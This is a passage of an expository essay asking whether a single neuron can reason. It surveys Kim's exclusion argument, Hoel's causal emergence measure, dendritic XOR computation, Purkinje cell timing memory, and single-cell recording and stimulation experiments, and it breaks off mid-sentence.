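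Reasoning seems to resemble both jade, which is two different minerals under one name, and rigidity, which has the same effects in any material. People accept some valid inferences more readily than others, probably because of how human brains work, and Martians might find different ones easy. But any system that draws only valid conclusions will reach true ones from true premises, whatever it is made of. A local reduction, which explains reasoning separately for each kind of system, could fully explain why people find some inferences easier and still miss this general pattern.

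Bickle replies more directly that much less varies between animals than Putnam and Fodor supposed. Sea slugs, fruit flies and mice all use cyclic AMP, PKA and CREB to form lasting memories. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that neuroscientists use psychological criteria to map brains, which also makes it less likely that psychological kinds have many different physical bases. These are good reasons not to assume that every mental property occurs in many materials. But both arguments concern nervous systems with a shared evolutionary history, and at least some cognitive tasks, such as addition, do not require any one material.

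A local reduction might also have to be very narrow, because human brains differ in many small ways and the physical property that is reasoning in one person might not be quite the same in another. Even a reduction that covered only one person on one day would identify that person's reasoning with a state of many connected neurons rather than the state of a single neuron.

### A trivial doctrine and a radical one

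Many neuroscientists think their science will eventually explain the mind. Gold and Stoljar (1999), in *A neuron doctrine in the philosophy of neuroscience*, argue that this "neuron doctrine" combines two claims. In the trivial claim, "neuroscience" includes any science that helps explain what the brain does, including psychology. The radical claim is that the biology of the nervous system will explain the mind by itself, and that scientists will eventually discard psychology.

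A simple argument makes the two doctrines easy to confuse: the mind is the brain, and neuroscience is the science of the brain, so neuroscience is the science of the mind. If "neuroscience" covers every science of the brain, the argument supports only the trivial doctrine. If it means biology alone, the conclusion does not follow, because a brain may have features that require psychology to describe. Marr's cash register, for example, is entirely electronic, but electronics alone does not explain why it should add prices.

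Gold and Stoljar also examine one of the best candidates for a purely biological explanation, Eric Kandel's work on learning in the sea slug *Aplysia*. With Robert Hawkins, Kandel proposed cellular explanations for several features of conditioning, including blocking. In blocking, an animal that already expects a shock after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Psychologists discovered blocking by studying behaviour, and a biologist needs their description to know what to explain in cellular terms. Gold and Stoljar conclude that neither this case nor the other arguments they consider support the radical doctrine.

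The doctrine's leading supporters do not deny emergence. Gold and Stoljar quote Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski, who describe emergent properties as high-level effects that depend systematically on lower-level phenomena and expect science to explain them. Barlow also allowed that a complete account of the brain might need a higher-level language, provided one could build its terms from the interactions of neurons. An emergentist who holds only that reasoning depends on how the cells work together can agree with them all.

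Patricia and Paul Churchland also defend a more extreme view, eliminative materialism, which holds that beliefs and desires, as common sense understands them, do not exist. Paul Churchland argued that brains represent things by activity vectors, lists of numbers that give the activity of each cell in a group. On his account, brains compute by turning one vector into another, not by storing anything like sentences and drawing logical conclusions from them. If he is right, the woman did not literally believe that it was Sunday. But it would not follow that a single neuron reasons, because a vector describes the activity of many cells, and each cell contributes only one number.

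### The exclusion argument

Kim's objection is harder to answer. He argued that if reasoning is distinct from the brain activity beneath it, reasoning has no effects. Let M be the woman's thought that it is Sunday and that the baker closes on Sundays, and let M\* be her conclusion that the shop is shut. P and P\* are the states of her brain on which M and M\* supervene. In a slightly expanded form, the argument is as follows:

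1. Suppose that M causes M\*.
2. Once P\* occurs, M\* must occur too. So M can bring about M\* only by bringing about P\*.
3. P\* is a physical event, and a physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Here that cause is P.
4. M is not identical with P, because a physically different system could have the same thought.
5. An event does not have two distinct sufficient causes, except in rare coincidences, as when two gunmen hit the same victim at once.
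6. So P causes P\*, and M causes nothing.

The same argument applies to her turning back, which also has a sufficient cause in her brain. Kim avoided this problem by rejecting the fourth step for mental properties that can be defined by their causes and effects, and he thought reasoning could be defined this way. If M is P, there is only one cause, and M does have effects.

Others reject the fifth step. Block calls it the Exclusion Principle and argues that it would rule out much more than mental causation. If brain states leave thoughts nothing to cause, then chemical states leave brain states nothing to cause, and so on down to the smallest particles. Physicists have not ruled out that matter can be divided without end, and if it can, the principle implies that nothing causes anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that, until physicists settle the question, nobody can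 be sure that cancer ever causes death.

Kim supported the fifth step by asking what would have happened without the physical cause. If M were also a sufficient cause, it would apparently have produced a physical event without any physical cause. Block replied with the example of Cain strangling Abel. If both men had eaten different food of exactly the same kinds for ten years, they would have consisted mostly of different molecules, but the strangling would still have killed Abel. So, without P, the woman might well have had the same thought through a slightly different brain state, and that state would have moved her legs.

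### What wholes can do on Kim's view

Kim denied that his argument shows that only the smallest parts of the brain do anything. In the passage that Block quotes, he wrote that "we must grant novel causal powers to micro-based properties at higher levels". A micro-based property is the property of consisting of certain parts, each with its own properties, that stand in a certain relation to one another. This is close to what Broad wrote as R(A, B, C).

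A whole can have causal powers that its parts lack. A ten-kilogram table, for example, can push a scale down to ten kilograms, and none of its legs can. In *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), Kim applied the point to the brain, writing that an assembly of thousands of neurons has causal powers that go beyond those of its individual neurons.

The exclusion argument therefore compares two properties of the same thing. M is a property of the woman, and so is P, the property of having a brain whose cells are active and connected in a particular way. If P does all the causing, the cause is still a state of the whole network. Reducing reasoning to that state does not attribute it to any single neuron, just as the table's weight does not belong to one of its legs. Emergentists who identify reasoning with an organised state of the network can accept Kim's whole argument. It is a problem only for strong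 emergentists and for people who think that reasoning depends on the network's state but is distinct from it.

If water and H₂O are one thing, neither can exclude the other as a cause. Block doubts that higher-level properties can be identified with physical ones in this way, because the same higher-level property can have different physical compositions. If a cell and a transistor can both carry out a step of addition, the property of carrying out that step cannot be identical with both of their physical properties. Kim would split the higher-level property into a cell version and a transistor version, which brings back the dispute about jade and rigidity.

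Another argument against emergence attributes mental properties to the parts. In 1979 Thomas Nagel argued that people consist entirely of matter, that they have mental properties, that physical properties do not logically imply mental ones, and that every property of a complex thing derives from its parts and how they combine. It seemed to follow that the basic parts of matter have mental properties, a view called panpsychism. *The Material Mind* replies that "derives" has two senses. If it means "follows by logic alone", the last premise is false of most things, including solid objects. If it means "follows with the help of laws about how parts combine", the premise is plausible but the conclusion no longer follows. Physicists, for example, use the bonds between a table's atoms to explain why the table is solid, without supposing that the atoms are solid.

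### Red targets and scarlet ones

Several philosophers think that a thought and a brain state can both be causes without either excluding the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to a person and a part of his body. When Gus steps on Lilian's toe, both Gus and his foot hurt her, but she has only one injury. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, describes Jessica Wilson's similar proposal that an emergent property has some of the causal powers of the property it depends on, and no others. On this view, when the woman's thought makes her turn back, it does so through a power that her brain state also has, so the effect is not produced twice.

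Stephen Yablo suggested in 1992 that the higher-level cause may even be the better one. He imagined a pigeon, Sophie, who is trained to peck only at red things and pecks at a scarlet target. The target's being red is the cause that is proportional to its effect. "Scarlet" is too specific, because she would also have pecked at crimson, and "coloured" is too general, because she would not have pecked at blue.

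Similarly, the exact state of 86 billion cells is a very specific cause of the woman's turning back. She would have turned back even if a few thousand of those cells had fired slightly later, but not if she had thought it was Monday. Her thought about Sunday seems to correspond to red, and the exact brain state to scarlet.

Critics accept the preference for "red" but deny that citing "scarlet" as the cause is wrong. James Woodward's *Proportionality* (2021) describes an objection from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose a quantity Y depends on another quantity X, and Y is 6 when X is either 3 or 22. If X is 3, it seems true that this caused Y to be 6, even though X being 22 would have had the same effect. Thomas Bontly adds that the preference for proportional causes may reflect only how people talk.

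Woodward accepts Shapiro and Sober's point and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. Saying that Sophie pecked because the target was coloured wrongly implies that she would peck at any coloured target, whereas saying that she pecked because it was scarlet only omits that she would also peck at other reds. On this view, the woman's exact brain state did cause her to turn back, but citing it leaves out most of what would have happened if things had been slightly different. This is enough to resist Kim's conclusion that the thought caused nothing at all.

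Proportionality doesn't always favour larger things, though. If a single cell's firing were the only difference between the cases where she turned back and those where she walked on, it might be a proportional cause too. This would not make the cell the reasoner, since a cup of coffee could make the same difference by keeping her alert.

Another strategy is to give the two causes different effects. The woman's thought explains why she turned back, and the exact brain state explains why she turned on her left heel at that moment. But turning on her left heel was already turning back, so the brain state still seems to have produced both. Supporters can reply that the thought and the brain state are not independent, so it is not a coincidence that both caused her to turn back, as it would be if two gunmen happened to shoot the same victim at once.

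### What to hold fixed

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that the exclusion argument depends on a mistake about how to test for causes. According to interventionism, X causes Y if changing X in a way that affects Y only through X would change Y. To find out whether a drug lowers blood pressure, for example, researchers change who takes it and try to make sure that the groups do not also differ in diet.

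The same test cannot separate a thought from a brain state. It would require changing M while keeping P fixed, to see whether the woman's behaviour changes. But M supervenes on P, so M cannot change while P stays the same. The impossibility of this experiment does not show that the thought has no effect. Similarly, testing whether heating a gas in a sealed bottle raises its pressure does not require keeping the motion of every molecule unchanged.

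A sensible experiment would be to tell the woman that it is Monday. Her belief would change, her brain state would change with it, and she would walk on to the shop. By Woodward's standard, this supports the claim that her belief about the day is a cause of what she does.

An opponent can object that changing someone's beliefs by telling her something also changes her neurons, and that her neurons control her movements. On a strict definition of an intervention, this second route to her behaviour means the experiment can't show that the belief had an effect. Woodward's framework makes an exception for changes to the states on which a cause supervenes, in this case the neural states. But the experiment then can't distinguish a belief that has effects from one that merely accompanies a brain state that does. An interventionist can answer that there is no further difference to find, because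 a belief is a cause if changing it reliably changes what the person does.

### Measuring causes at two levels

A defender of emergence could answer both Yudkowsky and Kim by measuring how much causal work a higher level does. *Emergence Spirals* calls for measures of emergence in reply to Yudkowsky. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel published the best-known measure in 2013 with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi. They argued that a coarse description of a system can carry more causal information than a fine one.

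Their measure, effective information, shows how much a system's present state determines its next state. An experimenter puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and records what happens next. Then

effective information = uncertainty about the next state − average uncertainty that remains once the present state is known

Both quantities are measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and n equally likely outcomes have log₂ n bits of uncertainty.

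Suppose a system has four states, a, b, c and d. From a, b or c, it moves at random to one of those three, so it may stay where it is. From d, it always stays in d.

| Present state | Chance of a next | Chance of b next | Chance of c next | Chance of d next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b or c | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the experimenter starts the system in each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time. The uncertainty about the next state is therefore log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Somebody who knows that the present state is a, b or c still has to guess among three outcomes, an uncertainty of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Somebody who knows that it is d has no uncertainty. The average is ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so

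effective information (fine) = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits

Now describe the system more coarsely, calling it "A" when it is in a, b or c and "B" when it is in d. A always leads to A and B always leads to B. With each set up half the time, the uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit, and knowing the present state removes all of it:

effective information (coarse) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The coarse description has the higher score, which Hoel calls causal emergence. This can also happen without randomness. If a, b and c all led to a, and d still led to itself, the fine description would again score 0.81 bits and the coarse one 1 bit, because the fine description would distinguish three causes that have the same effect. But a coarse description often does worse. If each of the four states led to a different one, the fine description would score 2 bits, while a two-state description can score at most 1.

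In the woman's case, a, b and c might be three patterns of brain activity that each amount to thinking the shop is shut, while d amounts to thinking it is open. If her brain moves unpredictably among the first three, her thought is a better predictor of what kind of state comes next than the exact pattern is.

The main criticism is that the experimenter uses a different mixture of starting states in each test. The fine test starts the system in d a quarter of the time, while the coarse test starts it in B, which is the same state as d, half the time. If the fine test also started in d half the time, and in a, b and c a sixth of the time each, the uncertainty about the next state would be 1.79 bits, and 0.79 bits would remain once the present state was known. The fine description would then score 1 bit, the same as the coarse one. If both tests started in d a quarter of the time, both descriptions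 would score 0.81 bits. The whole gain comes from changing the mixture, and with the same mixture at both levels, a coarse description can never score higher than the fine one.

Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee made a related criticism in 2022, arguing that the equal mixture comes from the theory, not the system. They also objected that an instruction such as "put the system in state A" is ambiguous because it does not specify which of a, b or c to use. The ambiguity makes no difference here, since all three behave alike, but in other systems the choice could affect the result.

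Hoel had defended the measure in 2017 by analogy with sending messages over a noisy line. Engineers choose which signals to send, and how often, to get as much information through as possible. In the four-state system, no mixture of starting states gives more than 1 bit. The coarse description reaches this maximum with an equal mixture, whereas the fine description needs an unequal one. That is an advantage for anyone who wants to predict or control the system. But it doesn't show that the coarse level has an influence that the fine level lacks, so it gives Kim little reason to change his mind.

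In 2025 Hoel published a revised theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0*. The original theory identified the single level with the most effective information. The new one treats a system's levels of description as slices of one larger object and calculates what each adds to the system's causal workings. Some levels add nothing, while others add something that a lower-level description loses. Hoel also proposes a measure of "emergent complexity", which is higher when these contributions are spread across levels more widely. Considering several levels suits brains better than choosing one, since cells, circuits and thoughts may all be worth describing. Hoel demonstrated the theory on small systems like the one above, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. Averaging over possible causes still requires deciding how much each one counts.

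Neither version measures reasoning. The four states could belong to a brain, a thermostat or a single neuron, and the scores would be the same. A high score means that a description captures reliable causes, so a neuron that responds predictably to its inputs could score well. Whether the neuron is also reasoning depends on what it computes from those inputs.

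## What a single neuron can compute

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts treated the nerve cell as a threshold unit and showed how networks of such units could carry out the operations of logic. A single unit is enough for each of the simplest operations:

| Operation | Weights | Threshold | The unit fires when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 and 1 | 1.5 | both inputs are active |
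| A or B | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | at least one input is active |
| not A | −1 | −0.5 | the input is silent |

In the last row, a silent input gives a sum of 0, which exceeds −0.5, while an active input gives −1, which does not.

If neurons could do no more than this, the emergence argument's premise that no neuron reasons would be fairly safe, even on the modest reading of "reasons". Fitch (2023, *Cellular computation and cognition*) notes that McCulloch and Pitts were interested in what the network computes rather than the single cell, and that the units in artificial networks have changed little since. Biologists' understanding of real neurons has changed a great deal in that time, though.

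### A closing rule that defeats a threshold unit

Suppose a seaside baker closes on Sundays in winter, but in summer opens only on Sundays. The shop is shut when it is either Sunday or summer, but not both. Logicians call this function "exclusive or".

Could a threshold unit with weights a and b and threshold θ fire on exactly the days when this shop is shut? It would have to meet four conditions:

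- Winter weekday (neither input active, unit silent): 0 ≤ θ
- Winter Sunday (unit fires): a > θ
- Summer weekday (unit fires): b > θ
- Summer Sunday (unit silent): a + b ≤ θ

Adding a > θ and b > θ gives a + b > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so a + b > θ. This contradicts the condition for summer Sundays, so no choice of weights works, however the neuron is trained.

Three units can compute this function. One computes "A or B" and another computes "A and B". The output unit receives the "or" unit's signal with a weight of 1 and the "and" unit's signal with a weight of −1, and it fires if the sum exceeds 0.5. On a winter Sunday only the "or" unit fires, so the sum is 1 and the output unit fires too. On a summer Sunday both fire, so the sum is 0 and the output unit does not fire. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite* explains that the earliest artificial networks could not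 compute this function because they had no layer between input and output, and that adding layers solved the problem.

The proof that a single unit cannot do this, although a network can, assumes that the unit adds all its inputs into one sum and that a larger sum never stops it from firing. Living neurons can violate both assumptions, so the proof does not show that a single living neuron cannot do it.

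### Branches that do their own adding

A neuron receives most of its input on its dendrites, the branching fibres in which Edwards located experience. Fitch explains that many dendrites contain channels that open when the voltage rises, so a branch can produce its own spike when enough of its synapses are active together. Each branch works roughly like a threshold unit, and the cell body works like another unit that adds up their outputs.

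Separate branches don't help with the seaside baker if all the inputs are excitatory, because an extra input could then never make the cell stop firing. They do help with a different problem. Suppose the baker closes on Sundays and the chemist's closes on Wednesdays, and a cell has to fire when the shop in question is shut. Its four inputs stand for Sunday, Wednesday, the baker's and the chemist's, with weights s, w, b and c. A single threshold unit would need

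s + b > θ and w + c > θ

to fire on the right days, and

s + c ≤ θ and w + b ≤ θ

to stay silent on the wrong ones. The upper line implies that the four weights add up to more than 2θ, and the lower line implies that they don't. A cell with two branches has no such difficulty. "Sunday" and "baker's" go to one branch, "Wednesday" and "chemist's" go to the other, each branch spikes only when both its inputs are active, and the cell fires when either branch spikes.

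In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel argued that a large pyramidal neuron works much like this. They built a detailed computer simulation of one from the hippocampus, activated dozens of its synapses in different arrangements, and found that the simple formula for a two-layer network predicted how fast it fired. The thin outer branches were the first layer and the cell body was the second. A year later Alon Polsky, Mel and Jackie Schiller tested the idea on real neurons in slices of rat cortex. Nearby inputs on one branch amplified each other once they were strong enough together, whereas inputs on different branches simply added up. This is direct evidence that branches do some of their own adding, but not that any cell uses this to solve a problem like the one about the shops.

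Even branches that cannot spike extend what a cell can do. Fitch describes how neighbouring excitatory signals on such a branch partly reduce each other's effect, so several signals may fire the cell when spread over two branches but not when they all arrive on one. The order of signals also matters. A sequence that runs along a dendrite towards the cell body produces a larger voltage than the same sequence in reverse, and some retinal cells use dendrites to detect the direction of movement.

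### Human dendrites that prefer moderate input

More input can stop some human neurons from firing. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, studied slices of cortex removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. They placed one electrode in a cell's body and another in its dendrite, and injected current. The dendrites produced a type of calcium spike that nobody had described before. It was largest when the current just reached the threshold, and it shrank as the current increased. According to the curve they fitted to their measurements, a current of twice the threshold would produce a spike about 8% of full size. In one cell, dendritic currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes made the cell fire, while smaller and larger ones did not.

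A unit with this kind of response can solve the seaside baker example by itself. If both inputs have a weight of 1 and the unit fires only when their sum is between 0.5 and 1.5, it fires when exactly one input is active, but not when neither or both are.

Gidon and colleagues demonstrated this only in a simulation. They gave a model cell two groups of 25 synapses, X and Y, on the same part of its dendrite. Either group alone set off a large dendritic spike, and both together set off a much smaller one. In the real cells, they injected current through an electrode instead of activating two separate sets of synapses. The dendritic spikes made the cell itself fire in 17 of 37 cells, and stronger dendritic current reduced the cell's firing in only 4 of the 12 cells suitable for that comparison. Matthew Larkum, one of the researchers, said in an article published by ECN Berlin that they still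 lacked information about how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active.

A dendrite that computes "exactly one" is of little use if the result never reaches the axon, so Li, Sun and Zang (November 2026) simulated the output of a whole cell in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*. When signals arrived at irregular times, either pathway alone made the cell fire, but both together held its voltage so high that it could no longer fire. This happened in at least 18 of 20 runs in each condition they repeated with different random inputs, and also in model cells of other shapes. The computation failed when all the synapses were active at the same instant.

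The result also depends on how active each pathway is. In one simulation by Li and colleagues, 140 synapses receiving 10 pulses a second each left the cell firing, but the same number receiving 40 a second silenced it. A single very active pathway could therefore have the same effect as two moderate ones, and the cell would wrongly treat a winter Sunday like a summer one. Li and colleagues say experiments on real neurons are still needed to show whether the full response occurs with normal synaptic input.

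### Imitating one cell with a deep network

Another way to estimate a neuron's power is to measure how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) fed varied patterns of synaptic input to a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict the simulated cell's output from the same input. An accurate imitation took seven layers in this early version, and between five and eight in the version they published in 2021. Much of this depth was needed because of the NMDA receptor, a channel that lets active synapses on a branch reinforce one another. When the receptor was removed from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, puts the size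 of the imitation at roughly 600 to 900 artificial units.

Both the cell and the network imitating it were computer programs, so the result is only as good as the simulation of the cell. It measures how hard the cell is to imitate with one particular kind of part, not how much useful work the cell does. A network that predicted how a falling leaf tumbles might need many layers too, even though the leaf isn't working anything out. The comparison is a little unfair because evolution has shaped how a neuron responds to its input, while a leaf's tumbling doesn't benefit the tree. ELSC leaves it to future work to find out which of these capabilities the brain uses.

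### Memory inside a cell

Reasoning usually draws on stored information, such as the baker's closing day. In the standard account, brains store what they learn in the strengths of synapses, the connections between cells. Some experiments suggest that a cell can also store information internally.

The best evidence comes from Purkinje cells, very large neurons in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. If a tone repeatedly comes a fraction of a second before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. Certain Purkinje cells normally fire dozens of times a second and hold the blink back. After training, they pause at the right moment. The usual explanation attributes the timing to a network in which different input fibres are active at different times after the tone, and learning changes the synapses of those active at the right time.

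Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues tested this explanation in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014). In ferrets, they replaced the tone with direct electrical stimulation of the fibres that end on the Purkinje cell, so the input had no changing pattern that could mark the time. The cells still learned to pause on time, even when a drug blocked the nearby inhibitory neurons. In *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (2022), Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues analysed such pauses one trial at a time, for trained intervals between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds. The pause began and ended later when the trained interval was longer. A single volley of input pulses was enough to trigger it, and further volleys made no difference. Gallistel and colleagues conclude that the cell itself measures the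 interval, stores it and reads it out.

These were recordings from living cells, but nobody has identified the molecule that stores the interval. Gornov, Moulin and Johansson (2026), in *Classical conditioning of Purkinje cell responses in vitro*, partly reproduced the learning in slices of mouse brain. The Purkinje cells learned to fire less in response to the input, but the reduction was not timed to the interval, perhaps because the recordings were too short. A review of 74 studies, *Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning* (2026), concludes that changes in synapses, in the cells themselves and in the wider circuit all contribute to this kind of learning. Only three of the studies both manipulated Purkinje cells and measured their activity. It is fairly well established that a Purkinje cell can learn when to pause, but less certain that it stores the whole memory.

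Single-celled organisms provide a different kind of evidence because they have no synapses in which to store memories. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) revisits experiments from the 1950s in which the psychologist Beatrice Gelber trained *Paramecium*, a swimming cell that eats bacteria. She repeatedly dipped a wire into the culture, and on every third trial she coated it with bacteria first. After the training, more cells clung to a clean wire than before. Cells exposed only to a clean wire showed no such change.

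Critics suspected that the cells were simply gathering where bacteria had come off the wire. Two of them repeated Gelber's result, but it disappeared when they stirred the liquid vigorously after training. Gershman and colleagues reply that stirring spreads the food around, so the wire no longer predicts it, and that animals also stop responding to a signal that has lost its predictive value. Stirring would abolish the response under either explanation, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. Other evidence is more favourable to Gelber. Her trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark, which would be odd if they were following traces of food. In a 1979 experiment, *Paramecium* learned to avoid a vibration that signalled an electric shock, but not when the vibration and shock occurred independently. Leftover bacteria can't explain that, although other experiments with shocks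 and heat gave inconsistent results.

Even if *Paramecium* learns, neurons may not learn in the same way, because a *Paramecium* has to find its own food, while a neuron has billions of others that can share the work. Gershman and colleagues argue only that neurons may have inherited some of the same molecular machinery, and that convincing evidence of learning in a free-living cell would make the findings on Purkinje cells less surprising.

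### A computer in every cell

Fitch uses evidence of this kind to argue that every neuron is a computer. In addition to the computation in its dendrites, a neuron contains networks of signalling proteins that can amplify, add and multiply. Its genes also switch one another on and off through combinations that work like "and", "or" and "not". Cells can keep some of these settings for decades, whereas synapses change constantly. Fitch estimates that a single neuron has about as much processing capacity as an artificial network from the 1990s.

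Fitch's case for a large memory inside the cell is weaker than it looks. As a cautious estimate, he treats each of about 1,600 proteins that control genes as either present or absent, and points out that they have far more possible combinations than the brain has synapses. But this compares the number of possible states with the number of storage sites. The 1,600 proteins would hold 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, while Fitch estimates that a neuron's synapses hold 1,000 to 10,000 bytes. He also mentions some 100,000 sites that control genes, which could hold about 12,500 bytes if the cell could set each one independently. He grants that it can't, that the cell needs these settings to stay alive, and that it is unclear how far they record an adult's experience.

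Calling a neuron a "computer" also does little to show that it can reason. Gene regulation of this kind occurs in yeast and in the liver, so a liver cell is also a computer in Fitch's sense, yet few people would conclude that livers reason. Reasoning would require computing that leads from premises to conclusions, and Fitch does not claim that single neurons do this. He writes that neurons never work alone, and that it is a mistake to study only cells or only networks.

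### What reasoning adds to a complicated function

To conclude that the shop was shut, the woman had to keep two premises available at once, combine them, and be ready to use the conclusion in further thinking. She could also have done this with premises she had never encountered together.

A neuron can hold some information for a short time. A trained Purkinje cell that receives one volley of pulses pauses its firing at the right moment a few tenths of a second later, so something inside it must track the time since the volley. The cell also stores the trained interval for much longer. But an interval is a single quantity, and the cell uses it in only one way. The experiments do not show a cell keeping two separate pieces of information and combining them to derive a third.

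In theory, dendrites help most with combining premises. The two-branch cell that handled the baker and the chemist's could have seven branches, one for each day of the week. Each branch would receive one input for "today is this day" and another for "the shop closes on this day", and would spike when both were active. The cell would give the right answer for all 49 combinations of day and closing day, so it would work for any shop that closes one day a week, including shops the woman had never visited. That is far better than the sign that lights up "shut" every Sunday, and someone who holds the modest view could reasonably call it a very small piece of reasoning.

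But the seven-branch cell is only a design. The experiments on rats indicate that real branches can detect inputs that arrive together, but nobody has found a neuron that uses its branches for a task like this. The design also relies on other cells to recognise the shop, recall its closing day and send the signal to the correct branch. And if the florist closes on the first Monday of the month, the cell cannot use that rule until it has new inputs and another branch, whereas the woman can use it the first time she hears it. Griffiths and colleagues call this ability productivity, and none of the experiments on single cells has tested for it.

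Reasoning also often takes several steps. If the shop is shut, the woman has no bread for lunch, so she may decide to try the supermarket. A signal in a neuron passes through stages in a fixed order, from synapse to branch to cell body, and the cell then sends a pulse to other cells. For the neuron to reason further from its own conclusion, that pulse would have to come back to it as a new input.

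*Deep neural networks using a single neuron* (Stelzer, Röhm and colleagues, 2021) describes a mathematical model in which one artificial unit receives its own earlier outputs through several loops with different delays, and the strength of each loop changes over time. With the right settings, the unit goes through the states of all the units in a deep network one after another and can replace a network of any size, so a single unit can carry out any number of steps. But the changing loop strengths serve as the original network's connection weights, so the organisation that the emergence argument attributes to a network is still there, spread out in time instead of space. Nobody has shown that a living neuron does anything similar.

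## What recordings, brain stimulation and small brains show

A design for a seven-branched cell shows what one neuron might do. Physiologists have to record from neurons, make them fire or silence them to find out what they actually do while an animal judges, remembers or infers. Some of the results fit Barlow's idea that a few cells carry a perception, while others suggest that large groups of cells are responsible.

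### A neuron as accurate as a monkey

In a well-known task, a monkey watches flickering dots on a screen for two seconds. Most jump about at random, but some drift together in one of two opposite directions, and the monkey reports that direction by looking at one of two lights. The task gets harder as the share of drifting dots falls. *Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision* (Newsome, Britten and Movshon, 1989) compared monkeys' performance on this task with that of their own neurons, and *The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992) extended the comparison to 216 neurons in three monkeys. The neurons were in area MT, a part of the visual cortex where most cells fire faster for motion in one direction. The researchers adjusted the position, size, speed and direction of the motion to suit each cell.

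A cell cannot indicate a choice by looking at a light, so the researchers needed a rule for turning its pulses into choices. They imagined a partner cell that preferred the opposite direction, and took the preferred direction of the more active cell as the choice. Suppose a cell fires 50, 60 and 70 pulses on three trials with motion in its preferred direction, and 40, 55 and 65 on three trials with the opposite motion. There are nine ways to pair a count from the first set with one from the second, and the first count is larger in six of them, so the rule would be right 67% of the time.

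Britten and colleagues defined the threshold as the share of dots that had to drift together for 82% of choices to be correct. In one experiment, it was 4.4% for the cell and 6.1% for the monkey. For 109 of the 216 cells, they found no statistically significant difference between cell and monkey. On average, the cells' thresholds were only 19% higher than the monkeys'. One cell had a threshold of 4.7%, compared with 13% for the monkey.

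This is remarkable accuracy for one cell, but the researchers' computer did the counting and comparing. The researchers also repeated the measurements on 86 of the cells while the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a spot, without judging anything, and the thresholds did not change. A cell does this well only on tasks that suit it. In *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area*, monkeys reported whether overlapping patterns moved as one or slid across each other. MT cells were on average less sensitive than the monkeys, though the best cells matched or exceeded them.

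### Cells that respond to one person

The cells that come closest to Lettvin's grandmother cells are in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from this region in eight patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. Each patient saw about 94 pictures of people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different views of whatever had made a neuron respond.

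They recorded 993 signals, 343 from single cells and the rest from small clusters. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different views of the same person or thing. One cell fired at all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but not at pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired at photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. A third signal, from a cluster, responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the activity matched the building the patient thought was shown.

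Each cell that Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded seems to respond to many people or things, and many cells presumably respond to each one. The researchers did not conclude that one cell codes for one person. Eight of the 51 signals responded to two different people or things, and a rough calculation suggests that the others would have too if the patients had seen more pictures. If someone knew 10,000 people and things and each cell responded to only one of them, the 94 pictures in a session would include the right one for fewer than one cell in a hundred. The researchers found a picture that triggered a response in 30 of the 343 single cells, or about one in eleven. Choosing pictures that interested the patient would have raised the proportion, but probably not by that much.

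These cells also take part in understanding language. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) reports that cells that responded to a particular noun fired again when the patient read a pronoun that referred to it. Some part of the brain must work out whom "she" refers to, but the recordings don't show that these cells do this. They may only receive the result.

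### Making cells fire

Recordings show what a cell's activity correlates with, but experimenters have to change that activity to find out what it causes. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) electrically stimulated MT neurons during the dot task. The monkeys then chose those neurons' preferred direction more often and more quickly. However, such a current reaches many cells at once.

In an experiment published in 2008, researchers taught rats to report weak electrical pulses in the part of the cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers. The rats responded by breaking an infrared beam with their tongues (*What do single neurons in the rat's brain contribute to movement*). The researchers then made a single neuron fire a short burst. The rats responded more often than on trials without stimulation, and on average the burst produced a response 5% of the time. Cells that appeared to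 be inhibitory had stronger and more variable effects than excitatory ones. In a follow-up, *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, Borst and Houweling (2018) found that strong activity in one very sensitive neuron could help a rat detect a touch.

Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, used light to activate chosen groups of cells in the same region in mice. A mouse that licked a spout when it noticed the stimulation got sugar water. The researchers aimed at between 5 and 200 cells and counted how many actually became active. Over 11 sessions with six mice, the chance of a response rose steeply with the number:
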